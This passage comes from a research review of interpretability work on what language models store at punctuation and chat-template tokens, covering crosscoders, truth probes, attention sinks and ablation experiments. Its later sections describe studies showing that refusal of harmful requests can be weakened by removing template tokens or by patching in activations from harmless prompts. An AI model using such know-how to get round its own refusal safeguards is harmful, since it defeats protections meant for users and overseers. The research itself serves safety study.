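and divided it by the same number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They applied the check separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed, because a split feature shows up in the reconstruction and a removed direction shows up in the error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the crosscoder with the usual penalty failed. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK version passed.

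Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. This is a heavy concentration, because Gemma's template adds only about eleven tokens to a single question and answer, counting role names and newlines. That is less than 4% of a 300-token exchange.

The 40% figure doesn't show how many of these latents are summary latents. A base model has little reason to represent turn markers, which are rare or absent in its training data, so a latent that only identifies a marker can be chat-only too. The figure also excludes latents that the two models share, including any that are active on ordinary words in the base model and also on template tokens in the chat model.

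The examples that the researchers describe are more informative:

| Latent | What it responds to | Contrast between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | None given here |
| 20384 | Unethical content based on stereotypes | 47.9 for a statement of dislike for French people, 0 for a question about building a bomb |
| 2138 | Questions about experiences, emotions and preferences | 57.1 for "When were you scared?", 15.7 for "When are people scared?" |
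| 14350 | False statements by the user | None given here |

The two questions about fear are nearly a controlled experiment. They share a template and a topic, but the latent's maximum activation falls by about 70% when the question is no longer about the model. If a latent like this fires on the template tokens after the question, it must be a summary latent, because those tokens are identical in both prompts.

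Other chat-only latents respond to jokes, missing information, requests to summarise and how long the answer should be. Each of these could affect how the answer should begin, so the tokens just before the answer would be a useful place to represent them.

Minder and colleagues also tested the labels more strictly than Li and colleagues did. They had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples of weak, medium and strong activation. They then tested whether the description could be used to tell new activating examples from texts with a similar meaning that did not activate the latent. The BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable whether or not they ranked among the most specific to the chat model. Among latents trained with the usual penalty, those most affected by the two labelling errors were also the hardest to interpret.

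The number of chat-only latents may still be too low, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total loss by 1.2, so it is selected over a chat-only latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias. It produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were more often split features.

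A crosscoder also can't show whether chat training created a feature or made an existing one fire in new places. For example, a latent for false statements that fires on template tokens could be newly learned, or it could be an old feature that now also fires at the end of a turn. Either could influence the answer. A later section describes a patching experiment that tests how much the template tokens matter.

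### Latents at full stops, commas and newlines

Summary latents may also appear at delimiters outside the chat template. *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) proposes that very common tokens reactivate the features from earlier text that best predict what comes next. These function tokens, which include punctuation, articles and prepositions, are the 122 most frequent tokens in a large text collection and make up 40% of it.

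The researchers ran 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and decomposed the vectors with Gemma Scope SAEs of about a million latents each. They linked a token to a latent if the latent fired on that token at least once. The table shows the share of latents linked to at least one token in each group:

| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.19% | 51.32% | 37.21% |
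| Full stop and comma | 32.01% | 62.45% | 49.78% |
| Full stop, comma, "the" and newline | 39.68% | 71.30% | 59.86% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 48.52% | 76.46% | 68.27% |

These shares would be high even if function tokens had no special role, because a token that occurs more often has more chances to be linked to a latent. Suppose a latent fires at random on one token in 100,000. A full stop that makes up 4% of the text occurs 200,000 times, so the chance of at least one link is

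$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000}\approx 86\%$$

For a word that occurs 50 times, the chance is 0.05%. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences for every token and count how many different latents fire.

Full stops activate more than twice as many latents at layer 20 as at layer 9. Frequency alone can't explain this, because the same full stops appear in all three columns. If the SAEs for the two layers have a similar number of active latents per token, the increase suggests that full stops take on information from the surrounding text as they pass through the model.

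Zhang and colleagues tracked three latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, labelled "Speak Chinese", "Russia" and "UK". In one prompt, they asked the model to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. The "Speak Chinese" latent first fired on "Chinese", and the "Russia" latent on "Russia". These latents then fired again on function tokens such as the colon, "the" and the newline. When the researchers changed only "Russia" to "UK", a different combination of latents fired on the same function tokens.

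This comparison is clearer evidence of summary latents than the counts are, because the latents changed while the tokens stayed the same. It also applies to chat templates, since the prompt's last token was the newline after the role name "model". Adding the "Russia" direction at that newline also changed the answer, as the later sections on editing discuss. But the comparison covers only two prompts and three latents, which the researchers chose because they were easy to interpret. It doesn't show how much of the vector at a typical newline consists of such summaries.

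Zhang and colleagues cite the massive activations at first tokens, full stops and newlines as further support for their hypothesis. If anything, these activations are a reason to doubt it, because they make the rest of the vector harder for attention heads to read. Both findings could still hold, because they may apply to different full stops. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline has massive activations, so later ones could carry more information. A researcher could test this in Gemma 2 by comparing the latents at full stops with and without massive activations.

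Models have a plausible reason to collect information at delimiters. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 627 billion tokens and tracked the loss separately for function and content tokens. The models learned to predict function tokens first. After that, most of the loss came from content tokens that follow function tokens. This is partly due to frequency, since function tokens make up 40% of the text by definition. But the word after a full stop is also hard to predict from the full stop alone, so the model has to use the earlier text.

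The last newline of an assistant header comes before every answer, so on its own it gives no information about which word should come next. Whatever the model uses to choose that word has to be in the newline's vector by the final layer, but an SAE may miss some of it. Minder and colleagues found that their crosscoders' reconstruction errors contained a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour, so the absence of a summary latent is weak evidence that the token holds no summary.

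## What probes can read at delimiters

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from an activation vector, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labelled examples and can find only what the labels describe. A sparse autoencoder instead learns the directions that best reconstruct the whole vector, so it can miss a property that contributes little to the vector.

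### Linear probes and difference-of-means directions

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the channels and turns it into a probability:

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Here $x$ is the residual vector at a chosen token and layer, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the gates described earlier. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. A simpler method is to average the vectors for each label and subtract one average from the other:

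$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

If researchers first subtract the overall mean from every vector, $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ works as a probe without further training.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose that truth moves a vector by +1 or −1 along $t=(1,0)$, and an unrelated feature adds a random amount between −2 and 2 along $f=(0.6,0.8)$. The difference of means recovers $t$ but misclassifies about 8% of statements, because the unrelated feature sometimes outweighs truth. Logistic regression finds $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $f$ and makes no mistakes. This direction is worse for editing, though, because it equals $1.25t-0.75f$, so adding it to a vector would change both features.

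Delimiters are a convenient place for either method. A full stop can attend to the whole sentence it closes, and the token is always the same, so differences between the activations at full stops must come from the earlier text or from position. Activations at a word can also differ because the words themselves differ. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that vectors at the last word of a statement sometimes clustered by word, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

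### The truth of a statement at its full stop

Marks and Tegmark first searched for the positions that affect a model's judgement of truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements and a false one that placed Chicago in Canada, then asked it to label the false one. They replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. This shifted the answer at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop) and at the end of the prompt. They took their probe data from the full stop at layer 15.

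Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "x is larger than y" and its opposite, were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. This held for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B and for every training method tested, which suggests that the probes had learned something that isn't specific to numbers.

However, the Spanish test can't distinguish truth from plausibility, because the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.95 on this dataset. Negated statements separate the two, since "Paris is not in France" is false even though "France" is the most likely country to follow "Paris is not in". On the negated Spanish statements, the correlation was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data made truth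 probes better at negated translations. The truth probes therefore detect something beyond plausibility, but it could be whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would record this. In their toy setup with a one-layer model, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. Whether the last statement was true therefore helps to predict the next one, and the full stop between them is a natural place to store that information.

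High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark tested whether it does by adding $\theta$ to the vectors of false Spanish statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They measured the resulting change in $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ as a fraction of the normal gap between true and false statements. A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement as true, or a true one as false, with its usual confidence.

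| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
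| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model the directions they learned from cities differed about sixfold in their effect on false statements. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction the model uses. The last row shows that labels can be misleading too, because a direction that separates likely from unlikely text also changed the model's answers about truth. The edit covered both the last word and the full stop, so the experiment doesn't isolate the full stop's effect.

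That contribution seems to differ between models. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues intervened on punctuation tokens and found them necessary and sufficient in several layers of GPT-2. They found this far less in DeepSeek and not at all in Gemma.

### The coming paragraph at a double newline

A double newline comes between two paragraphs, so its activations might describe either one. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B with 1,000 texts, each containing two paragraphs on unrelated topics. They copied the double newline's activations at every layer into a prompt with only a beginning-of-sequence token and a double newline, then let the model continue. This is a transfer rather than a probe because the model itself does the decoding.

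The researchers then compared each continuation with the original second paragraph, using the cosine distance between sentence embeddings (0 means the same direction). The average distance was 0.973 for the blank prompt and 0.214 with the copied activations. Because copying the final layer reveals the next token, they also tried blank prompts that included the paragraph's true first word, which gave a distance of 0.616, or its first two words, which gave 0.303. The activations at the double newline therefore held slightly more information about the paragraph than its first two words do. But the continuations often lost part of the topic. In one example, a paragraph on alternative energy storage became one on alternative energy sources.

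A follow-up with the same lead author, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, added a trained linear map. They generated up to a million texts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the map to turn the activations at each double newline into an embedding of the next paragraph. A separate decoder then turned the embedding back into text. A language model graded how well the results matched the original:

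| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity to the original | Related topic or closer | At least moderate detail in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | Not given |
| Activations copied to a blank prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Model with the full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Giving the model the first five tokens produced a similarity of 0.50, so the linear map extracted about as much information as five tokens would. The map captured topics well but details poorly, while copied activations produced details more often but missed the topic more than half the time. Part of the map's advantage may come from learning during training what paragraphs in this collection usually discuss.

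The blank prompt is also too easy a baseline to beat. A paragraph in an article about volcanoes is probably about volcanoes, and a linear map could pick that up from many earlier tokens in the article. Training one on the last word of the previous paragraph would show how much the double newline adds beyond that word.

The closest available comparison again used Gemma 2 9B, with 20 pairs of unrelated topics. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues copied activations from each token within ten positions of the double newline and measured how similar the output was to the second paragraph. Average similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the double newline, 0.48 at it and 0.65 for tokens after it. Gemma has separate tokens for the full stop that closes a paragraph and the double newline that follows, so the low figure includes the full stop. The full stop can attend to almost the same text as the double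 newline, but at the full stop the model only has to predict a line break. What a delimiter encodes seems to depend at least as much on the text after it as on the text before it.

The prompts for these two-topic texts named both topics, so the model could have retrieved the second topic from the prompt at the double newline without planning the paragraph. The information also arrives late in the network. When the researchers combined early layers from a prompt about kidney disease with later layers from one about monster trucks, layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence on which topic the model wrote about.

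They also tried to read an outline of the whole answer from the newline after the prompt, which in Llama 3's template would be the last token of the assistant header. Only 54% of the decoded outlines matched the answer's subject at least moderately, and only 24% shared even minimal detail with it, compared with 57% for the linear map on single paragraphs. This token may therefore encode the answer's subject but little of a plan for it.

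### Harmfulness and refusal at the end of an instruction

Chat templates allow a more controlled comparison between an ordinary token and a template token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token before the answer. Both can attend to the whole instruction. The paper tests Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

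Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so a probe trained on ordinary cases could be reading either. Zhao and colleagues separated them with the model's mistakes. They first averaged the vectors of harmful instructions that the model refused ($\mu_{\text{ref}}$) and of harmless instructions that it accepted ($\mu_{\text{acc}}$). For any other instruction with vector $h$, they computed

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{ref}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{acc}})$$

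A positive score means the instruction is closer to the refused harmful ones. A harmful instruction that the model wrongly accepted should score above zero if the position encodes harmfulness and below zero if it encodes refusal.

In all three models, the average scores followed harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last template token. This difference appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Because the template tokens are identical in every prompt, this is good evidence that their vectors encode a summary of the conversation, including the decision about how to answer.

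These are averages, so they don't show how often the reading would be right for a single prompt. The kinds of instruction also came from different public datasets, and differences in wording between the datasets could affect the clusters. For example, the harmless requests that the model refused came from a dataset designed to provoke such refusals.

An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. They gave a model harmless instructions, such as a question about how to "kill the lights", and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". When they added the harmfulness direction, a difference of means taken at the end of the instruction, the model tended to answer affirmatively, for example with "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, taken at the last template token, it still answered "No".

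Removing the template tokens after the instruction also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This drop is weaker evidence about where refusal is encoded, because the models may refuse less simply because the prompt no longer looks like their training data. The models also still refused most of the requests, so the template tokens cannot be the only source of the decision.

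### Emotion at the colon before a reply

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar change between the user's message and the assistant's turn. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the story tokens from the 50th onwards and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions that explained much of the variation in emotionally neutral text. The resulting difference-of-means directions were not derived from delimiters in particular, so they allow a fair comparison between positions.

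The researchers applied these directions to eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply. At the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, the readings correlated with those over the first 20 tokens of the reply at $r=0.87$. At the punctuation that ended the user's message, the correlation was 0.59. The readings at the two delimiters were barely correlated ($r=0.11$).

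Eight prompts are very few, and the correlation of 0.87 may be inflated. The direction for "loving" rose at the colon in every case. If the calculation pooled all emotions, a direction that is always high at the colon and in the reply would raise the correlation without helping to predict any particular reply. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg. The reading for "terrified" was higher with the dangerous dose, and the difference peaked at the colon in late layers. The colon was the same in both prompts, so the difference came from the dose.

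The study also includes a logistic regression probe trained to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even if the speaker did not express it. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71% to 83% in four of five conditions and 39% in the fifth, compared with about 7% by chance. But when the researchers ran it on natural documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A truth or refusal probe tested only on data like its training data could fail in the same way.

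### Sinks as tags on other tokens

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that delimiters leave information on other tokens, through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". An attention sink catches the attention of later tokens, and its value vector gives them all the same tag. The tagged tokens then continue through the residual stream, where deeper layers can distinguish them from untagged ones. In Phi-3 Medium, a head in layer 3 had two sinks. Its outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to, and similar groups appeared in layer 17.

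A toy task shows how a tag could be useful. The input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, and the model has to average the numbers after the separator. A number $x_i$ has the vector $(x_i,-1)$ and the separator has $(0,-s)$. In the first layer, attention scores are dot products, so every later number scores $s$ with the separator and $x_ix_k+1$ with another number $x_k$. For $s=20$ and numbers between 0 and 1, nearly all the attention goes to the separator. The value matrix deletes the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator passes on $(0,20)$:

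| Token | Before the first layer | Added by attention | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number before the separator | $(x_i,-1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(x_i,0)$ |
| Separator | $(0,-20)$ | $(0,20)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Number after the separator | $(x_i,-1)$ | $(0,20)$ | $(x_i,19)$ |

In the second layer, a simple choice of weights makes each attention score the product of the two tokens' second entries. The last number's score is 361 with every tagged number and 0 with every other token, so its attention averages exactly the numbers after the separator.

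The separator's vector is the same in every list, yet the model gets useful information from it, so near-constant sink vectors are compatible with tagging. But a constant tag can only mark which tokens came after the separator, and can't encode the content of the text before it.

The later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, makes the stronger claim that probes can read semantic information from the tags, including whether a statement is true. A constant tag can't explain this by itself. Tokens may divide their attention between two sinks with constant value vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that each token receives $a v_1+(1-a)v_2$, where $a$ can vary with the text. In that case, the information about truth must already have influenced the attention scores, and the sinks only pass it on. Alternatively, the full stop's own value vector may vary, either because this full stop has no massive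 activations or because its smaller components survive normalisation.

The truth-probe results suggest that massive activations don't necessarily hide information from a probe. Each of Marks and Tegmark's statements was a single sentence, so its full stop was the first in the text. According to the earlier measurements, a text's first full stop has no massive activations in LLaMA-2-13B but probably does in LLaMA-2-70B, and truth probes worked well in both models. This is expected, because subtracting the mean removes a massive value that is the same in every text and lets the probe read the small components at full size. An attention head, however, receives the vector after RMSNorm, which made those components about 35 times smaller in the earlier example. A probe on the residual stream can therefore overstate what later tokens receive from a sink, and a probe trained on the value vectors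 would be a better test.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that the idle-head explanation applies to the first token and that tagging explains sinks later in the text. The lengths of the sinks' value vectors could help to test this, because an idle head needs a sink with a short value vector, while tagging needs a longer one. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* offers some support for tagging. Its classifier detects false output using only attention to sinks, and relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors.

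The evidence that models depend on tags is weaker. Zhang, Khan and Papyan compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three different methods, then gave each version up to five worked examples before each question in a general knowledge test. The three versions performed similarly without examples, but the one that kept its sinks improved the most as examples were added. Tags could help by marking where one example ends and the next begins. But the methods also change many other weights, so the gap can't be attributed to the sinks alone.

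## Experiments that delete or replace activations at special tokens

Probes can't show which information a model uses, so researchers also change activations and measure what happens to the output. The meaning of the result depends on what they put in its place:

| Replacement | What the model loses |
|---|---|
| Zero | The constant part of the activation and the part that varies with the text |
| The average over many texts | Only the part that varies with the text |
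| The activation from another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts |
| The activation from another model | Whatever the two models compute differently |

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried both zeros and averages on the massive activations of two Llama 2 models. They changed the values once, at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model), and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measured perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five question-answering tests:

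| Massive activations | 7B, perplexity on WikiText | 7B, accuracy | 13B, perplexity on WikiText | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four values to zero destroyed the 7B model's ability to predict text. Both damaged models scored slightly below the 40% or so expected from random guessing, given that three of the five tests offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four. Replacing the values with their means instead raised perplexity by no more than 0.02 on any of the three collections.

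The reason this points to a bias rather than a message is easiest to see by splitting the activation into two parts:

$$a(\text{text})=\bar a+\varepsilon(\text{text})$$

The mean $\bar a$ is the same for every text, so any information about a particular text has to be in $\varepsilon$. Replacing the activation with its mean deletes $\varepsilon$, and the model performs as well as before, but setting it to zero also deletes $\bar a$, and the model collapses. The model therefore depends on a large constant, much as a linear layer $y=Wx+b$ depends on its bias $b$. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as "fixed but important biases".

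RMSNorm helps to explain both results. In the 7B model, the standard deviation of each of the two largest activations is 5.5% of its mean. If the two values rise and fall together, as they should if the ratio between spike channels is fixed, RMSNorm removes nearly all of this variation, so very little of $\varepsilon$ could have reached the attention heads. Zeroing, by contrast, would reduce the denominator for token A in the earlier example from 35 to about 1. The ordinary channels would then reach the attention heads 35 times larger, and the key that made the token a sink would be gone.

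As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. This control is weak because changing 0.2 to 0 is a tiny edit compared with changing 2,557 to 0. The mean replacement is more convincing because it typically moves the largest activation in the 7B model by about 141, roughly 700 times the median, and still has no effect.

The experiment changed only two channels per token, and the more than 4,000 others could still hold information about the text. The result at position 0 was also partly guaranteed, because activations there can't depend on later words. The first full stop or newline in the 7B model is a more informative case because it can attend to everything before it, and constants could replace the massive activations there too.

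### Rescaling channel 447 in GPT-2

A much smaller edit shows how a massive activation attracts attention. In the smallest GPT-2, channel 447 is the largest of the three channels that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced. It reaches about 3,000 at the first position, and normalisation divides it by roughly 100. Rescaling it before normalisation would also alter every other channel. Rescaling it afterwards, just before attention, isolates its effect on the first token's key. If the value rises by $\delta$, the score that a later query $q_i$ gives to the first position changes by

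$$\Delta s_i=\frac{\delta\,(q_i\cdot w_{447})}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $w_{447}$ holds the key weights for channel 447. The other tokens' scores stay the same, so attention to the first position rises whenever $q_i\cdot w_{447}$ is positive.

On a ten-word prompt, raising the value increased attention to the first position for 99.9% of combinations of head and later position in layers 4 to 11. Lowering the value reduced this attention. Almost every query in these layers therefore has a positive product with $w_{447}$, whichever word it comes from. The queries of a longer prompt showed a similar pattern. Larger massive activations have the same effect in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2.

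A bias would produce this regularity, but the edit doesn't show how much of the sink depends on channel 447. Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the key weights for all three channels and still found 65.2% of the attention in place. A positive contribution from one channel also doesn't guarantee a positive total score. In one head of layer 7, most queries scored negatively with the first token's complete key, which includes GPT-2's key bias. The first position can still receive most of the attention if the other keys score lower. The experiment also made only a small edit and measured attention, so it doesn't show the effect on the model's text.

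Another experiment trained a GPT-2-sized model with the entire vector at the first position replaced by a learned constant after every MLP. The model still gave that position substantial attention, although the values there stayed between −3 and 3, so a constant is enough to create a sink. The ordinary models trained for comparison collapsed partway through training, so the losses can't be used to tell whether the constant helped or hurt.

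### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Replacing activations with their mean has a very different effect at commas. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models track whether a text is positive or negative. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open base model, one-sentence film reviews followed by the words "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

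Their main tool was directional ablation, which removes one direction from a vector and leaves the rest. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the simplest version is

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

They found $u$ by training a direction on short template sentences about films, so that exchanging the component along it between a positive and a negative sentence would reverse the model's answer. They measured accuracy and the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect labels:

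| Change | Reduction in score gap | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Remove random directions at every token | Under 1% | Under 1 point |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Replace each comma's whole vector with the average comma vector | 17% | 19 points |

Replacing the whole comma vector with the average one did about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction, so sentiment seems to be nearly all the useful information that the commas held for this task. The average vector keeps whatever is constant across reviews, including a massive activation if there is one. The damage must therefore come from losing what differed between reviews. LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, worked without the variation in its massive activations.

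How much of the model's judgement passes through the commas depends on the measure. By accuracy, the commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, or nearly half, the figure Tigges and colleagues emphasise. By score gap, they account for 18 of 71, or about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when the model's label for a review changes, so it can exaggerate the effect on reviews the model barely got right. Accuracy also starts at 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it. The random directions are a good control for the directional edits, but the whole-vector replacement has no control. Averaging the vectors of an equally common word, such as "the", would provide one.

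A second experiment compared commas directly with the phrases before them. Each prompt described how two people felt about parties, then said that they had been invited to a gala and asked how one of them felt. Tigges and colleagues replaced value vectors with those from a prompt in which the preferences were reversed. They also froze the attention weights, because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the altered tokens. With fixed weights, replacing $v_j$ with $v_j'$ changes a head's output by

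$$\Delta o_i=a_{ij}(v_j'-v_j)$$

The gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" fell as follows:

| Value vectors replaced | Change in score gap |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The model got about half of the phrase's sentiment from the single comma that summarised it, and the rest from the words themselves, which were still in the prompt.

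This share seems to grow with distance. Tigges and colleagues used a version of the prompt where each preference ended with a full stop, and inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each one. They divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. It could have risen because the full stops mattered more or because the phrases mattered less, and we can't tell which from these figures. The ratio of 0.29 is also much lower than the ratio of about 1 for commas, so the importance of punctuation varies a lot with the prompt's wording.

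Such summaries also form at ordinary words. In GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues found one at the second mention of "movie", where two attention heads wrote sentiment that later heads read. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads also wrote the relevant preference to the repeated name and to the word "feels" near the end of the prompt. These words come after the relevant content and before the point where the model uses it. A comma may hold a summary because of the same positioning, not because it is a delimiter.

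### Chat-model activations at template tokens

The template tokens before an answer are in a similar place, between the user's message and the reply. Minder and colleagues tested their importance by combining activations from Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They ran the same conversation through both models, built a mixed set of vectors at layer 13 and passed it through the remaining layers of the chat model:

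$$h_t=\begin{cases}h_t^{\text{chat}} & \text{if } t \text{ is a template token}\\ h_t^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The experiment used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. The KL divergence between the mixed model's predictions and the chat model's was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over nine early tokens. With natural logarithms, 0.507 means that a token drawn from the mixed model is about 1.7 times as likely under that model as under the chat model, as a geometric average.

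The nine tokens are the second to the tenth of the response. Minder and colleagues left out the first because the model predicts it from the last template token, whose vector is already the chat model's, so its divergence would have been close to zero by construction. The model predicts each later token from a position whose vector comes from the base model, so any improvement must come through attention to the template tokens.

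The comparison that matters is with a run that uses base-model vectors everywhere. Minder and colleagues plot this baseline without printing its value, but their other results imply that it is about 1.0 for the early tokens. Their most chat-specific latents halved the divergence there, and the template patch did equally well or slightly better. They also report that the divergence is more than three times as large over the early tokens as over full responses, so the full-response baseline should be roughly a third of 1.0 or less. The table shows how far each addition reduced the divergence from the baseline, with the estimates for the template patch derived in this way:

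| Added to the base-model vectors | Reduction, early tokens | Reduction, full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-model vectors at template tokens only | About 50% | At most about a third |
| The more chat-specific half of 3,176 latents, at every token | 50% | Not stated |
| The less chat-specific half, at every token | 6% | Not stated |
| All the crosscoder's latents, at every token | 78% | 59% |

Patching a handful of template positions therefore reduced the divergence at the start of the answer about as much as adding 1,588 latents wherever they were active. The comparison is slightly uneven because the template patch copies whole vectors, including everything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. About half of the early divergence remains, so the chat model's behaviour also depends on other positions.

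The same figures could have a less interesting explanation. Gemma's turn markers may have been rare in the base model's training data, so its vectors at those positions could be close to meaningless. The chat model's later layers would then receive noise in place of information about who is speaking, and almost any sensible vector would be an improvement. Gemma's official template often breaks the base model, which gives this explanation some support, and work on an earlier crosscoder for the same two models avoided the template for that reason.

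Chat training gives the markers a function that their text alone doesn't provide. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that in three of four model families, much of a reserved token's authority comes from its identity rather than its spelling. But a marker can have this authority even if its signal is the same in every conversation. The patch could be restoring such a signal, for example "the assistant speaks next", rather than a summary of what the user asked.

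Some of the chat-only latents described earlier respond to the content of the question, and many fire mainly on template tokens, so the signal at those tokens is unlikely to be purely constant. However, this doesn't show how much of the 50% reduction comes from such content. To measure that share, a researcher could borrow the idea of mean replacement and run the patch again with each template token's chat-model vector averaged over many conversations. The improvement from the base vector to the average would come from repairing the format, and any further improvement from the average to the real vector would come from information about the conversation. A simpler version would use template vectors from a different conversation.

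### Refusal and the tokens before the reply

An experiment within a single chat model avoids the problem of untrained markers. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared how much the decision to refuse depends on the user's instruction and on the template tokens that follow it. They tested six chat models: two versions of Gemma 2, Llama 2 7B, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length, so every position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other.

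Generating and grading a full reply after every edit would have been slow, so the experiment used a difference-of-means probe (harmless minus harmful) at the last template token in the final layer. A higher reading means the model is more likely to comply. In cross-validation, the probe separated harmless from harmful requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%.

While the model processed the last template token of a harmful prompt, Leong and colleagues replaced the value vectors at earlier positions with those from the harmless partner. They tested the instruction's values and the template's values separately. They left the last position unchanged because a change there would affect the probe directly. They then expressed the change in the probe's reading as a fraction of the normal gap between the two prompts, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the harmful prompt gets the same reading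 as its harmless partner.

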